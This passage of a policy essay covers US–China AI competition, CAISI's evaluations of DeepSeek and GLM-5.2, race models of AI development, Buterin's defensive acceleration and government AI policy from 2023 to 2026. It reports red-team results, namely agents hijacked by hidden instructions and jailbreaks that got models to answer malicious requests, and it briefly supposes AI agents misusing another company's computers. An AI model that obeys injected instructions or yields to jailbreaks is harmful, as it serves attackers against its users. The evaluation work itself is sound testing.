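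The American government has tried to show that American models are safer than Chinese ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released R1, a strong model that anyone could download. In its AI Action Plan that July, the Trump administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, to evaluate Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 tests.

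The widest gaps were in security. CAISI tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material they had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those running on leading American models. When the testers used a common "jailbreak", a trick for getting round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading claims from the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did.

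DeepSeek's models were also less capable. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best, and one American model matched DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The evaluation had an obvious political purpose. It called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025), and the testers worked for a secretary who used their results to promote American products. This probably affected which numbers he mentioned, though it doesn't make them wrong. DeepSeek did about as well as its rivals on science and general knowledge, according to the security trade site iHLS. CAISI also ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers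 instead of testing the company's service, as Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The scores therefore apply to companies that host the model themselves, and users of DeepSeek's app may get different results.

Two later evaluations were less favorable to American developers. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from a company founded in Beijing.

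| | DeepSeek, September 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | About 8 months behind | About 6 months behind |
| Cost | An American model was 35% cheaper on average | Cheaper than its closest American match on 5 of 7 tests | Not reported |
| Agent hijacking | 12 times as likely as American models | Not reported | No publicly known attack worked |

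American models still held out longer than GLM-5.2 against attacks that CAISI tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, and it never refused to develop cyberattacks in ten tests. Z.ai had a commercial reason to prevent hijacking, which costs its customers money, but not to prevent help with a pathogen, which harms strangers. GLM-5.2 is only one model, but its results suggest that Chinese developers will catch up first on the safety that customers pay for, leaving American developers ahead mainly on the safety that customers don't notice.

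### What buyers and allies have chosen

NIST's own announcement reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, which is the most awkward fact for the commercial argument. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, claims more than 10 billion downloads for all of China's open models, according to Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'*.

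Downloads are free, and many people download a model only to try it, so these figures don't show what a bank would trust. But weak safeguards evidently haven't put many developers off. A foreign government may even feel safer with a Chinese model on its own computers than with an American service that Washington could cut off.

In early 2025 Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from official use, and Italy's privacy regulator acted to block the app. They were worried mainly about where their citizens' and officials' data would go. American companies can benefit from that worry without doing any extra safety work.

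No one seems to have studied AI buyers the way Grennan and Town studied stent buyers. A researcher could test whether business use of DeepSeek changed more after CAISI's announcement than use of a similar Chinese model that CAISI hadn't tested. Until someone does, the best evidence is what executives say. Some told the Council on Foreign Relations that they wanted proof of control, but none of them was choosing between an American and a Chinese model.

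### Weapons that obey

Another argument is that armed forces can use only the systems they can control, so alignment makes a military stronger. This argument is stronger than the commercial one, because an enemy will try to hijack every system it meets, and a commander can't rely on a weapon that might be turned against its own side. However, it justifies only work on obedience and security, and a swarm of drones that does exactly what its commander intends is no safer for anyone else.

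Armed forces have also been willing to automate a great deal when they were afraid, and a government that expects to lose a war may well use a system it can't control. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They also worry that officers will rely too much on AI's judgement in a crisis, much as hospitals relied on a sepsis tool that performed poorly.

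### Guarding the lead

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without paying to train it, so one theft could erase an eight-month lead. Competition with China is probably a stronger argument for securing the weights than for any other safety measure, because security keeps the weights from terrorists as well as rival governments and doesn't make the product worse for customers.

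Security has limits, though. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that skilled state spies may get through even strict security, as Soviet spies did with the Manhattan Project. A rival can also copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the better model's answers.

Other advocates want to slow China down by denying it advanced chips. Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" of democracies that would build AI quickly while blocking their rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use their lead to gain "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that supported them. Amodei's main aim was to protect democracy. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had linked such a lead to safety more directly, writing that the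 United States could give up part of a healthy lead to do extra alignment work.

The United States does have a lead, but nobody knows how much of it came from the chip controls, because we can't observe how far China would have got without them. The United States has also loosened the controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A complete ban might be dangerous. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator then raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. This was one moderator's judgement in a 12-player game.

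It is also unclear who would use the lead to slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay is only about a sixth of the eight-month American lead over China, so the United States could take several such delays and stay ahead. But Anthropic's closest rivals are American, and any of them could overtake it in those six weeks. American developers can use the national lead only by slowing down together, which takes an agreement or a rule, and politicians often cite the race with China as the reason not to have one.

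### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

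A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus "enmity" if its rival's AI works. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose an American team leads a Chinese team by 0.3, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the Americans choose a safety level of 0.8, the Chinese team can win by choosing just under 0.5, for an expected payoff of about 0.5. Losing would give it only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it chooses the lower safety level and wins.

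If the Americans choose 0.6 instead, the Chinese team would have to go below 0.3 to win. That is worth no more than accepting defeat, which gives it 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it has no reason to cut corners. The Americans win, with a 40% chance of disaster. In general the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This gives the following chances of disaster:

| American lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
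| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

A lead over a rival gives an AI team time to take precautions, but competition shrinks that lead. This is an argument for guarding model weights, since a team whose rival has just stolen its work can't take precautions without falling behind.

Chip controls could raise or lower the chance of disaster. If they widen the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 50%. Amodei's entente would raise enmity through military superiority and lower it through the offer to share benefits, but nobody has measured either effect.

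Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. If capabilities vary between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability face an average 50% chance of disaster, while two teams that know both capabilities face a 67% chance. This is a reason to hesitate before publishing exactly how far behind China is, though developers already publish many scores.

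Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which rules out the argument that safety helps a team compete. If precautions sped up development, each team would take them in order to win. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. A team that expected to suffer most from its own disaster would be more careful.

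*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a later model with a more pessimistic result. Even an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter the players from racing if it would hit everyone. The intuition is that a player who holds back would still suffer the catastrophe if a rival caused it.

### Spreading AI instead of inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks governments worry too much about who invents a technology first. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that the United States overtook its rivals around 1900 because its many ordinary engineers helped spread new machinery widely through the economy, even though Germany led in some of the most advanced science, including chemistry. On this view, the winner in AI will be the country whose factories, hospitals and offices use it most.

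Safety advocates can also argue that people use AI more when they trust it. But most American firms that don't use AI say it isn't relevant to them, so making AI safer may do little to spread its use, except in fields like medicine and banking. Accelerationists can cite Ding too, since rules may slow the spread of AI.

Ding's theory also weakens the case for guarding weights and restricting chips. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI spreads gradually, a country can stay competitive without being the first to develop it, so a lead of eight months would matter much less. An advocate could say without contradiction that the lead is decisive for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and that spread is decisive for everything else. But few politicians who talk about winning the race say whether they mean developing superintelligence first or spreading AI widely.

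### Whether the race is real

Katzke and Futerman criticise racing on its supporters' own assumptions. Suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They see three dangers:

- China would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the data centres. If its spies could steal the technology, it would have less reason to attack, but the Americans would lose their lead.
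- An AI can give a decisive advantage only if it improves very suddenly, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of it.
- The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so winning could end American democracy.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. Their example gives each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their explanation. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. If racing alone were worth 9, that chance would need to be more than one in two.

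Inspections could provide that confidence, and Katzke and Futerman think they would work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, when the companies training the most capable models also sell chatbots to the public.

They also explain why a government might race anyway. If it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the government doesn't, racing looks like the smaller risk. This reasoning treats the 20% as fixed, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

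Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, doubts that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's article, which draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting the story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has adopted the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that if the United States were consistently racing, it wouldn't sell China good chips.

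There is some evidence against him. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI had become a new field of strategic competition between great powers, according to *Çin’den yapay zeka yavaşlama çağrılarına yanıt*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. But Chen also asked for faster work on controlling AI's risks. Although Chinese companies are clearly competing with American ones for customers, that doesn't mean their government is trying to build superintelligence first.

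### How Beijing heard it

In his essay of 12 September 2026 on pacing AI development, Amodei also asked Washington to stop China from buying powerful chips and the machines that make them. He called for tougher action against smugglers and against Chinese companies that use foreign data centres remotely (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Two days later the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026).

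Chinese experts interviewed in the same newspaper for *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) said that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI down want to contain China.

Xiang Ligang, an expert cited by Chinese state media, identified a real tension in Amodei's plan, though state media have a strong interest in discrediting limits on China's chip supply. Asianet Newsable quotes Xiang as saying that Amodei admits any global slowdown would need China's cooperation, yet also wants to restrict its access to chips and widen the American lead. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China didn't slow down. If Americans promote safety as a way to beat China, Chinese officials have little reason to trust an American proposal that both countries adopt the same safety measures.

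The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in May 2026 for the first time since 2024, and during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September they agreed to set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the Indian news agency IANS. A working channel might let one country warn the other about a dangerous failure, but neither arrangement limits what either country builds or lets one check what the other is doing.

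## Defensive acceleration and safety as a business

The United States and China find it hard to agree to slow AI because neither trusts the other to keep its word. Some safety advocates instead look for protection that doesn't depend on an agreement. Cleaning the air in a city's schools makes it harder for disease to spread there, whatever foreign laboratories are doing, and a company that repairs its software is harder to hack. Defensive acceleration is the attempt to develop technologies like these faster.

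Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after Andreessen published his manifesto. Buterin agreed that delaying technology does great harm, but he thought its direction mattered as well as its speed, and that the profit motive alone wouldn't lead it in the right direction. People in both camps liked the essay. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin in 2024 for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thought it might be the only thing ever praised by both Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes.

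### What the "d" stands for

Buterin called his idea d/acc, a play on e/acc. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He thinks defence makes decentralisation and democracy easier. Switzerland can leave a great deal of power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people turn to a strong protector, whom they may never get rid of. Technology can also make defence easier. Faster vaccines, for example, would give governments less reason to pursue people who spread a disease.

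An experiment among Ethereum users also influenced him. He suggested that a scheme that shared out grants according to small donations should also let people pay to reduce the grant of a project they thought harmful, and "lots of people hated it". He concluded that groups without a central authority are bad at punishing harm, so it helps if they can build a defence and avoid arguing over what is harmful.

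| Kind of defence | Threat | Some of Buterin's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Missile defence, satellite internet, towns that can manage without distant suppliers |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, germ-killing lamps, wastewater monitoring, faster vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking, spam and surveillance | Secure chips in phones, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove they are citizens without saying who they are |
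| Information | Scams and falsehoods, where people may disagree about who the attacker is | Prediction markets, and Community Notes, the corrections on X that appear when people with different politics approve them |

He thinks the most underrated physical defence is the ability to live without long supply chains, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from disrupted supplies.

### The older idea behind it

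People have tried to favour defensive technology for a long time. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era who taught defensive warfare to cities under attack, hoping to make conquest impractical.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper, according to Nielsen (2024). He doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but thought people might change the order in which technologies arrive. *Differential technological development* quotes a later definition of his, which is to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks (threats to humanity's survival).

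In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into advice for governments and other funders. Their model is clean energy, where solar panels give people a safer substitute for coal. Other technologies can reduce the harm an existing one does. They concluded that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology.

Buterin describes d/acc as a rebranding of this idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. But his 2023 essay barely discusses slowing anything down, which probably explains some of its popularity with accelerationists. His historical examples, such as cleaner city air and the recovering ozone layer, show that people can fix what technology damages with deliberate effort. In those cases people had years of visible damage to learn from, but an engineered pandemic might give them only weeks.

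### Clean air as a worked example

To put the idea into practice, a funder picks a threat, estimates whether new tools will help attackers or defenders more, and pays for the defence before the attack becomes easy. Suppose the threat is an engineered virus that spreads through the air. Such attacks are getting easier. Buterin writes that someone can already design a genetic sequence and have a laboratory make and ship it within five days. Scientists can't make a vaccine until they have identified the virus, but clean air works against any airborne virus, and it's hard to see how anyone could use an air filter as a weapon.

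Suppose a classroom holds 25 people and its ventilation supplies 175 litres of clean air a second. The 2023 American engineering standard ASHRAE 241 calls for 20 litres a second per person in classrooms when there is a risk of infection, or 500 litres a second here. Three portable air purifiers could supply the difference. If they cost $250 each, last five years, and together use about $215 of filters and electricity a year, that comes to about $15 a person a year. The people in the room would breathe in about 65% less virus.

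Now suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others, four in five of them through the air of rooms like this one. With machines in every room, the figure falls to

2.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35) = 1.2

The epidemic would still grow, but people could end it by cutting the remaining infections by about a sixth, for instance by staying at home when ill. If only half the rooms had machines, each infected person would infect 1.85 others on average, and people would have to cut infections by nearly half. In his second essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends this way. Filters have already reduced its spread, and it dies out because 60% of people put on a mask when a pocket air tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive.

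In 2026 these filters are ordinary consumer goods, but the ASHRAE standard is voluntary and most building codes don't require anything like it. Companies also sell lamps that emit far-ultraviolet light, which kills germs in occupied rooms. Researchers are still studying the lamps' long-term safety and the ozone they produce. Balvi, a fund set up with what Buterin describes as an accidental cryptocurrency windfall, pays for research on these lamps and for air filtering in several countries.

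Protecting the roughly 50 million pupils in American public schools would cost about $750 million a year, at $15 each. This is little compared with the trillions of dollars that Covid-19 cost the country. But a school that buys the machines gets fewer colds and absences in return, while most of the protection against a pandemic goes to people outside the school.

### When attackers have the same tool

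Air filters are an unusually easy case. A system that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it, including attackers. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

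Suppose a program has 200 flaws, and defenders and attackers each have a tool that finds 90% of them. If the tools' misses are independent, the defenders leave 20 flaws unrepaired and the attackers find about 18 of those, though they need only one. For the attackers to find less than one on average, the defenders would have to miss fewer than one flaw in 180. But if both sides use the same tool, and it always misses the same 20 flaws, attackers who start later find only flaws that the defenders have already repaired. Defenders may therefore gain more from getting a tool early than from having a slightly better one.

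Users also have to install the repairs. If 95% of 10,000 computers get one, the other 500 remain vulnerable, and attackers can study the repair to learn where the flaw was.

Buterin is fairly hopeful about computer security. Hackers could steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency by breaking into wallets, yet most of it has remained safe for over a decade. He also argued in 2023 that wallets should do more to help people understand what they are signing. But people with a fortune at stake still lose to attackers who find one weak point. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after a doctored screen showed its staff a harmless-looking transaction.

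Buterin has also said that attackers can have the advantage in one field without causing disaster, because defenders may have it in another. That may be true of wars between armies, which fight in many ways at once, but good computer security doesn't help someone who has caught an engineered virus.

### Buterin's brake for very capable AI

The objection to d/acc that Buterin found most compelling came from safety advocates who expect AI to match people within about three years and far surpass them three years later. They argue that nobody could rebuild the world's air systems and software that quickly, so governments also have to slow dangerous AI down. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that his own forecasts ranged from five years to 500, and that defensive work matters even if the time is short, because people who want more time should know how they would use it.

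Buterin's 2025 essay adds two ways to slow AI down. The milder one is legal liability for harm. He would hold users responsible first, because they decide what an AI does, but also the companies that build or deploy it, because users may be too poor to pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making owners liable for harm done with equipment that an AI takes over. Under that rule, if OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face's computers to do something catastrophic in July 2026, Hugging Face might have had to pay, although it was a victim. The rule would give every company with powerful computers a reason to secure them, though it seems harsh. Buterin admits that liability wouldn't restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

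If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. A component in each industrial AI chip would let it run only if three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, signed a permission every week. The same signatures would apply to every chip, so the three bodies couldn't let one country's chips run while stopping another's. Consumer computers would be exempt. He thinks a year in which governments treated AI as a wartime emergency could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

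Under this scheme, a 99% cut would also end most existing AI services, because developers run their models on much the same chips that they use for training. The scheme is in tension with Buterin's distrust of central power, since any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. He would presumably answer that none of them could use this power to gain an advantage.

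He is much more worried by proposals to put advanced AI in the hands of a single body. In each of nine polls of his social media followers, a majority preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to a monopoly with a ten-year head start, whoever held the monopoly. But he doesn't trust competition to prevent a monopoly. A single program once ran more than 70% of Ethereum's network, and it took deliberate pressure to bring that share below 45%. A small lead in AI could grow by itself if better models help to build the next ones faster.

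Buterin calls both measures temporary stopgaps. He expects laptops to match today's supercomputers within about five years, after which controls on industrial chips would achieve little. The defences would have to be ready by then.

### Start-ups, prizes and project lists

Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, had helped the British government create its AI Safety Institute. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) writes that governments can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating a dangerous technology, or inventors can "strengthen the shield" by building a better defence. He calls better defensive technology "close to a free lunch". He shortened the name to def/acc, and he says less about decentralisation in his version.

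His programme began in London in September 2024. Founders received a living allowance for 12 weeks while they looked for partners and ideas. Entrepreneur First could then invest $125,000 for an 8% stake, valuing the company at about $1.6 million, and another $125,000 that would turn into shares later. Microsoft offered the autumn group up to $350,000 in cloud computing credits.

It is hard to tell how these companies have done. The investor, now called Entrepreneurs First, raised $200 million in 2026 and said its companies were worth over $16 billion in total. But it has backed start-ups of every kind, and Clifford lists its successes on his website without saying which, if any, came from the def/acc programme.

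The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants faster scientific and industrial progress, works on projects that investors might not fund. In August 2025 it published The Launch Sequence, a list of proposals for using AI to speed up science and strengthen security. One of them, the Great Refactor, would use about $100 million to have AI rewrite 100 million lines of widely used code by 2030 in a programming language that rules out a common class of flaws. Thousands of companies use this software for free, but none of them has much reason to rewrite it.

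Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, founded the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund to make safety profitable. At its launch in April 2025, the fund offered start-ups $100,000 each. Ralston's article in Transformer describes three of the fund's companies. Chimera Cybersecurity protects small businesses from hackers, AIUC insures AI agents, and Lucid Computing offers cryptographic proof of where a company's AI is running. Ralston does not report any returns, and the companies are too young to have much of a track record.

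### Threats without a customer

Ralston argues for safety start-ups on the grounds that progress depends on trust. He points to air passengers, who board without hesitation, and to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that he says makes the internet economy possible.

Aviation is weak support for the business part of this argument, because passengers owe much of their safety to certification and public accident investigation, which no start-up could have sold them. Cybersecurity is a better example because companies buy a lot of it, but they buy it to protect themselves. A shop pays to keep thieves out of its own accounts and has less reason to pay to keep its computers from being used to attack someone else.

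| Protection | Who suffers without it | Who has reason to pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking hackers | Mostly the company attacked | That company |
| Insurance for AI agents | The company using the agent | That company |
| Clean air in schools | Pupils, their families and everyone they might infect | Schools, for a small part of the benefit |
| Early detection of new viruses | Most of the world | Governments and donors |
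| Checking a model for hidden goals | Possibly everyone | Developers, if a customer or regulator insists |

The companies Ralston has described most fully so far are near the top of this table, as one would expect from a fund that needs returns, though he says the fund has also invested in work on biological threats. He acknowledges that misaligned AI, permanent dictatorship through surveillance and the loss of a shared reality are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions" and need public investment, international cooperation and sustained research. He also says that safety "will not scale through philanthropy or regulation alone".

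A product sold for profit can also help with a problem that isn't profitable to solve. A bank might pay Lucid Computing to prove that its customers' data stayed in one country. An agreement to limit AI training would need inspectors who could check where the chips are, and Buterin lists location checks among the ways to carry out his own version of a pause. By then, the technology might already exist because banks had paid for it. Investors could look for more products like this, though some parts of the defence may have no paying customer.

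### Nielsen's objections

In his first essay, Buterin wanted people to build profitable things that protect humanity. Two days later, Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised the essay as better thought through than most visions of its kind and asked how the market would have to change. He argued that safety is often a public good, as Berger and Oehlsen also say, and that d/acc appeals mainly to builders' values.

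His example is the Covid vaccines, whose makers kept almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Suppose a company could spend $2 billion to be ready for the next pandemic, and there is a 5% chance that one comes while its equipment still works. If one came, the vaccine would be worth $1 trillion to the world and earn the company $20 billion. On average the company would get only $1 billion back, so it wouldn't invest, although the world would gain $50 billion on average. If the vaccine earned $200 billion, the company would get $10 billion back on average and would invest. A government could achieve the same by promising in advance to buy the vaccine at a good price.

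Buterin didn't answer Nielsen by name, but much of the 2025 essay is about how to pay for public goods. He favours methods that let many people decide what gets funded, such as quadratic funding, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations and a central fund makes up the difference. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, while a single $100 donation gets it only $100. Buterin concedes that this turns into a popularity contest, in which obscure but important software gets nothing.

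His newer method, deep funding, asks jurors smaller questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, because people are bad at judging large totals. In one study, participants offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds and about the same to save 200,000. Anyone can submit an AI model that answers all the comparisons, and the jurors check a random sample to decide how much weight each model gets. This might distribute money well, but somebody still has to provide it, and the companies building AI have access to far more money than any fund of this kind.

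Buterin's preference for open technology makes the financing harder. Balvi requires the projects it supports to be open source, so anyone can use and inspect their designs. A start-up that has sold an 8% stake to an investor may want to keep its designs secret. Buterin notes that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, are proprietary, and thinks this reduces public trust in them. He admits that working without central control gets in the way of many business models.

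Nielsen also doubts that people can sort technologies into defensive and offensive. Many countries with nuclear weapons call them defensive. Clifford's favourite example, missile defence, has the same problem. He writes that a well-known book imagining a nuclear war would end happily after a few pages if missile defence were better. But in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, partly because a country with a good shield might be more willing to strike first and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Buterin accepted in his first essay that the categories are blurred, and compared them with "freedom", a word that remains useful although people argue about its exact meaning. That is a fair reply for air filters but a weaker one for a system that finds software flaws, because there the disputed cases are the ones that matter.

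Nielsen points out that people who follow Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, already dislike central control, so their poll votes are weak evidence of what the public thinks. He is also less optimistic than Buterin that people will eventually merge with AI through brain–computer interfaces and so keep up with it. In principle anyone can change open-source software, but very few people can in practice, and Nielsen expects most people to become more dependent on the toolmakers.

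Nielsen worries most about what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and would be trivial to make if anyone knew how. Governments and inventors usually respond more strongly as a threat grows, as they did with the ozone hole, and Nielsen thinks d/acc would strengthen that response. But if a recipe for ruin exists, he sees no sensible protection except not discovering it. Buterin's pause might delay an AI system that was about to find one, but it would do nothing about a recipe that someone had already published.

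## Which versions governments took up, 2023 to 2026

Protections that no customer pays for depend on governments to fund or require them. Safety advocates have told officials for years that safety leads to abundance. Many officials now say so too, but they back the claim with laws or funding much less often.

### What counts as taking hold

A government can take up an argument in its words, its laws or its spending. A health minister can say that hospitals will buy more AI once somebody has tested it, a law can require developers to submit their models for testing, and a budget can fund a laboratory with engineers to run the tests. A government can do one of these without the others, for example by requiring accident reports but employing nobody to read them.

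A government's wording is the weakest evidence that it took up safety advocates' argument. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that in 2018 innovation ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a statement that emphasised economic growth together with trust in AI and its adoption. That was four years before ChatGPT, so a government that linked trust to adoption in 2023 wasn't necessarily influenced by safety advocates.

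Laws and budgets can also be misleading evidence of the argument's influence, because officials may have acted out of fear after an event and used the argument only as a pleasant way to explain their decision. The clearest sign of this is an official who knew the argument, resisted it, and changed course after such an event.

### Safe and innovative, 2023 and 2024

The British government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, made the trust argument almost in full. The government reasoned that people would adopt AI faster if they trusted it, and that Britain would gain investment and jobs as a result. But the paper imposed no new duties. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields, and the government put off deciding whether to write the principles into law.

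Within weeks, Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models, which became its AI Safety Institute. The reason was probably different. Kraus thinks the world "woke up" to AI in early 2023, when ChatGPT was spreading and the pause letter appeared. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration at a summit at Bletchley Park. The declaration included the phrases "enormous global opportunities" and "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but not the claim that preventing the harm would bring the opportunities.

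In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the United States Senate, presented the SAFE Innovation framework, named for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values) and explainability. He called innovation the north star of AI policy, and warned that AI's development would slow or stop if people didn't believe it was safe. He then held nine private forums with company heads, researchers and union leaders. The resulting plan, released in May 2024, proposed at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left most of the rules to Senate committees, which never got a broad AI law through Congress.

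President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further. It said that realising AI's benefits required reducing its risks, which is the precondition claim, and it made developers report to the government on the training and safety tests of any model above a very high threshold of computing power. This duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, so the binding part of the order depended on security, although the preamble spoke of benefits. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

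At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, which called AI safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". Sixteen companies also made safety commitments at the summit. Neither the declaration nor the commitments were legally binding.

The trust argument reached binding law mainly in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Its first article lists promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI as one of the law's purposes, and the act requires testing, documentation and oversight for high-risk uses. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, so ChatGPT can't have been the original reason. But concerns about competition nearly led the EU to drop the rules for general-purpose models. According to Kraus, France proposed those rules but opposed them about 18 months later, after Mistral, a French start-up, had raised €105 million.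 Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and a former French minister, warned that the cost of compliance "could kill Mistral".

### California's veto

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

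Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), his main reason was that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings. His veto message also warned that the bill could curtail innovation and create a "false sense of security", because a small specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one.

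Newsom used a version of the trust argument against a safety law. If people trust a certificate that misses many of the dangers, they will take risks they would otherwise avoid. This is a fair worry about any inspector, but supporters of the bill could reply that the most dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, and that nobody knows during training where a general-purpose model will be used.

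### Safety becomes security in 2025

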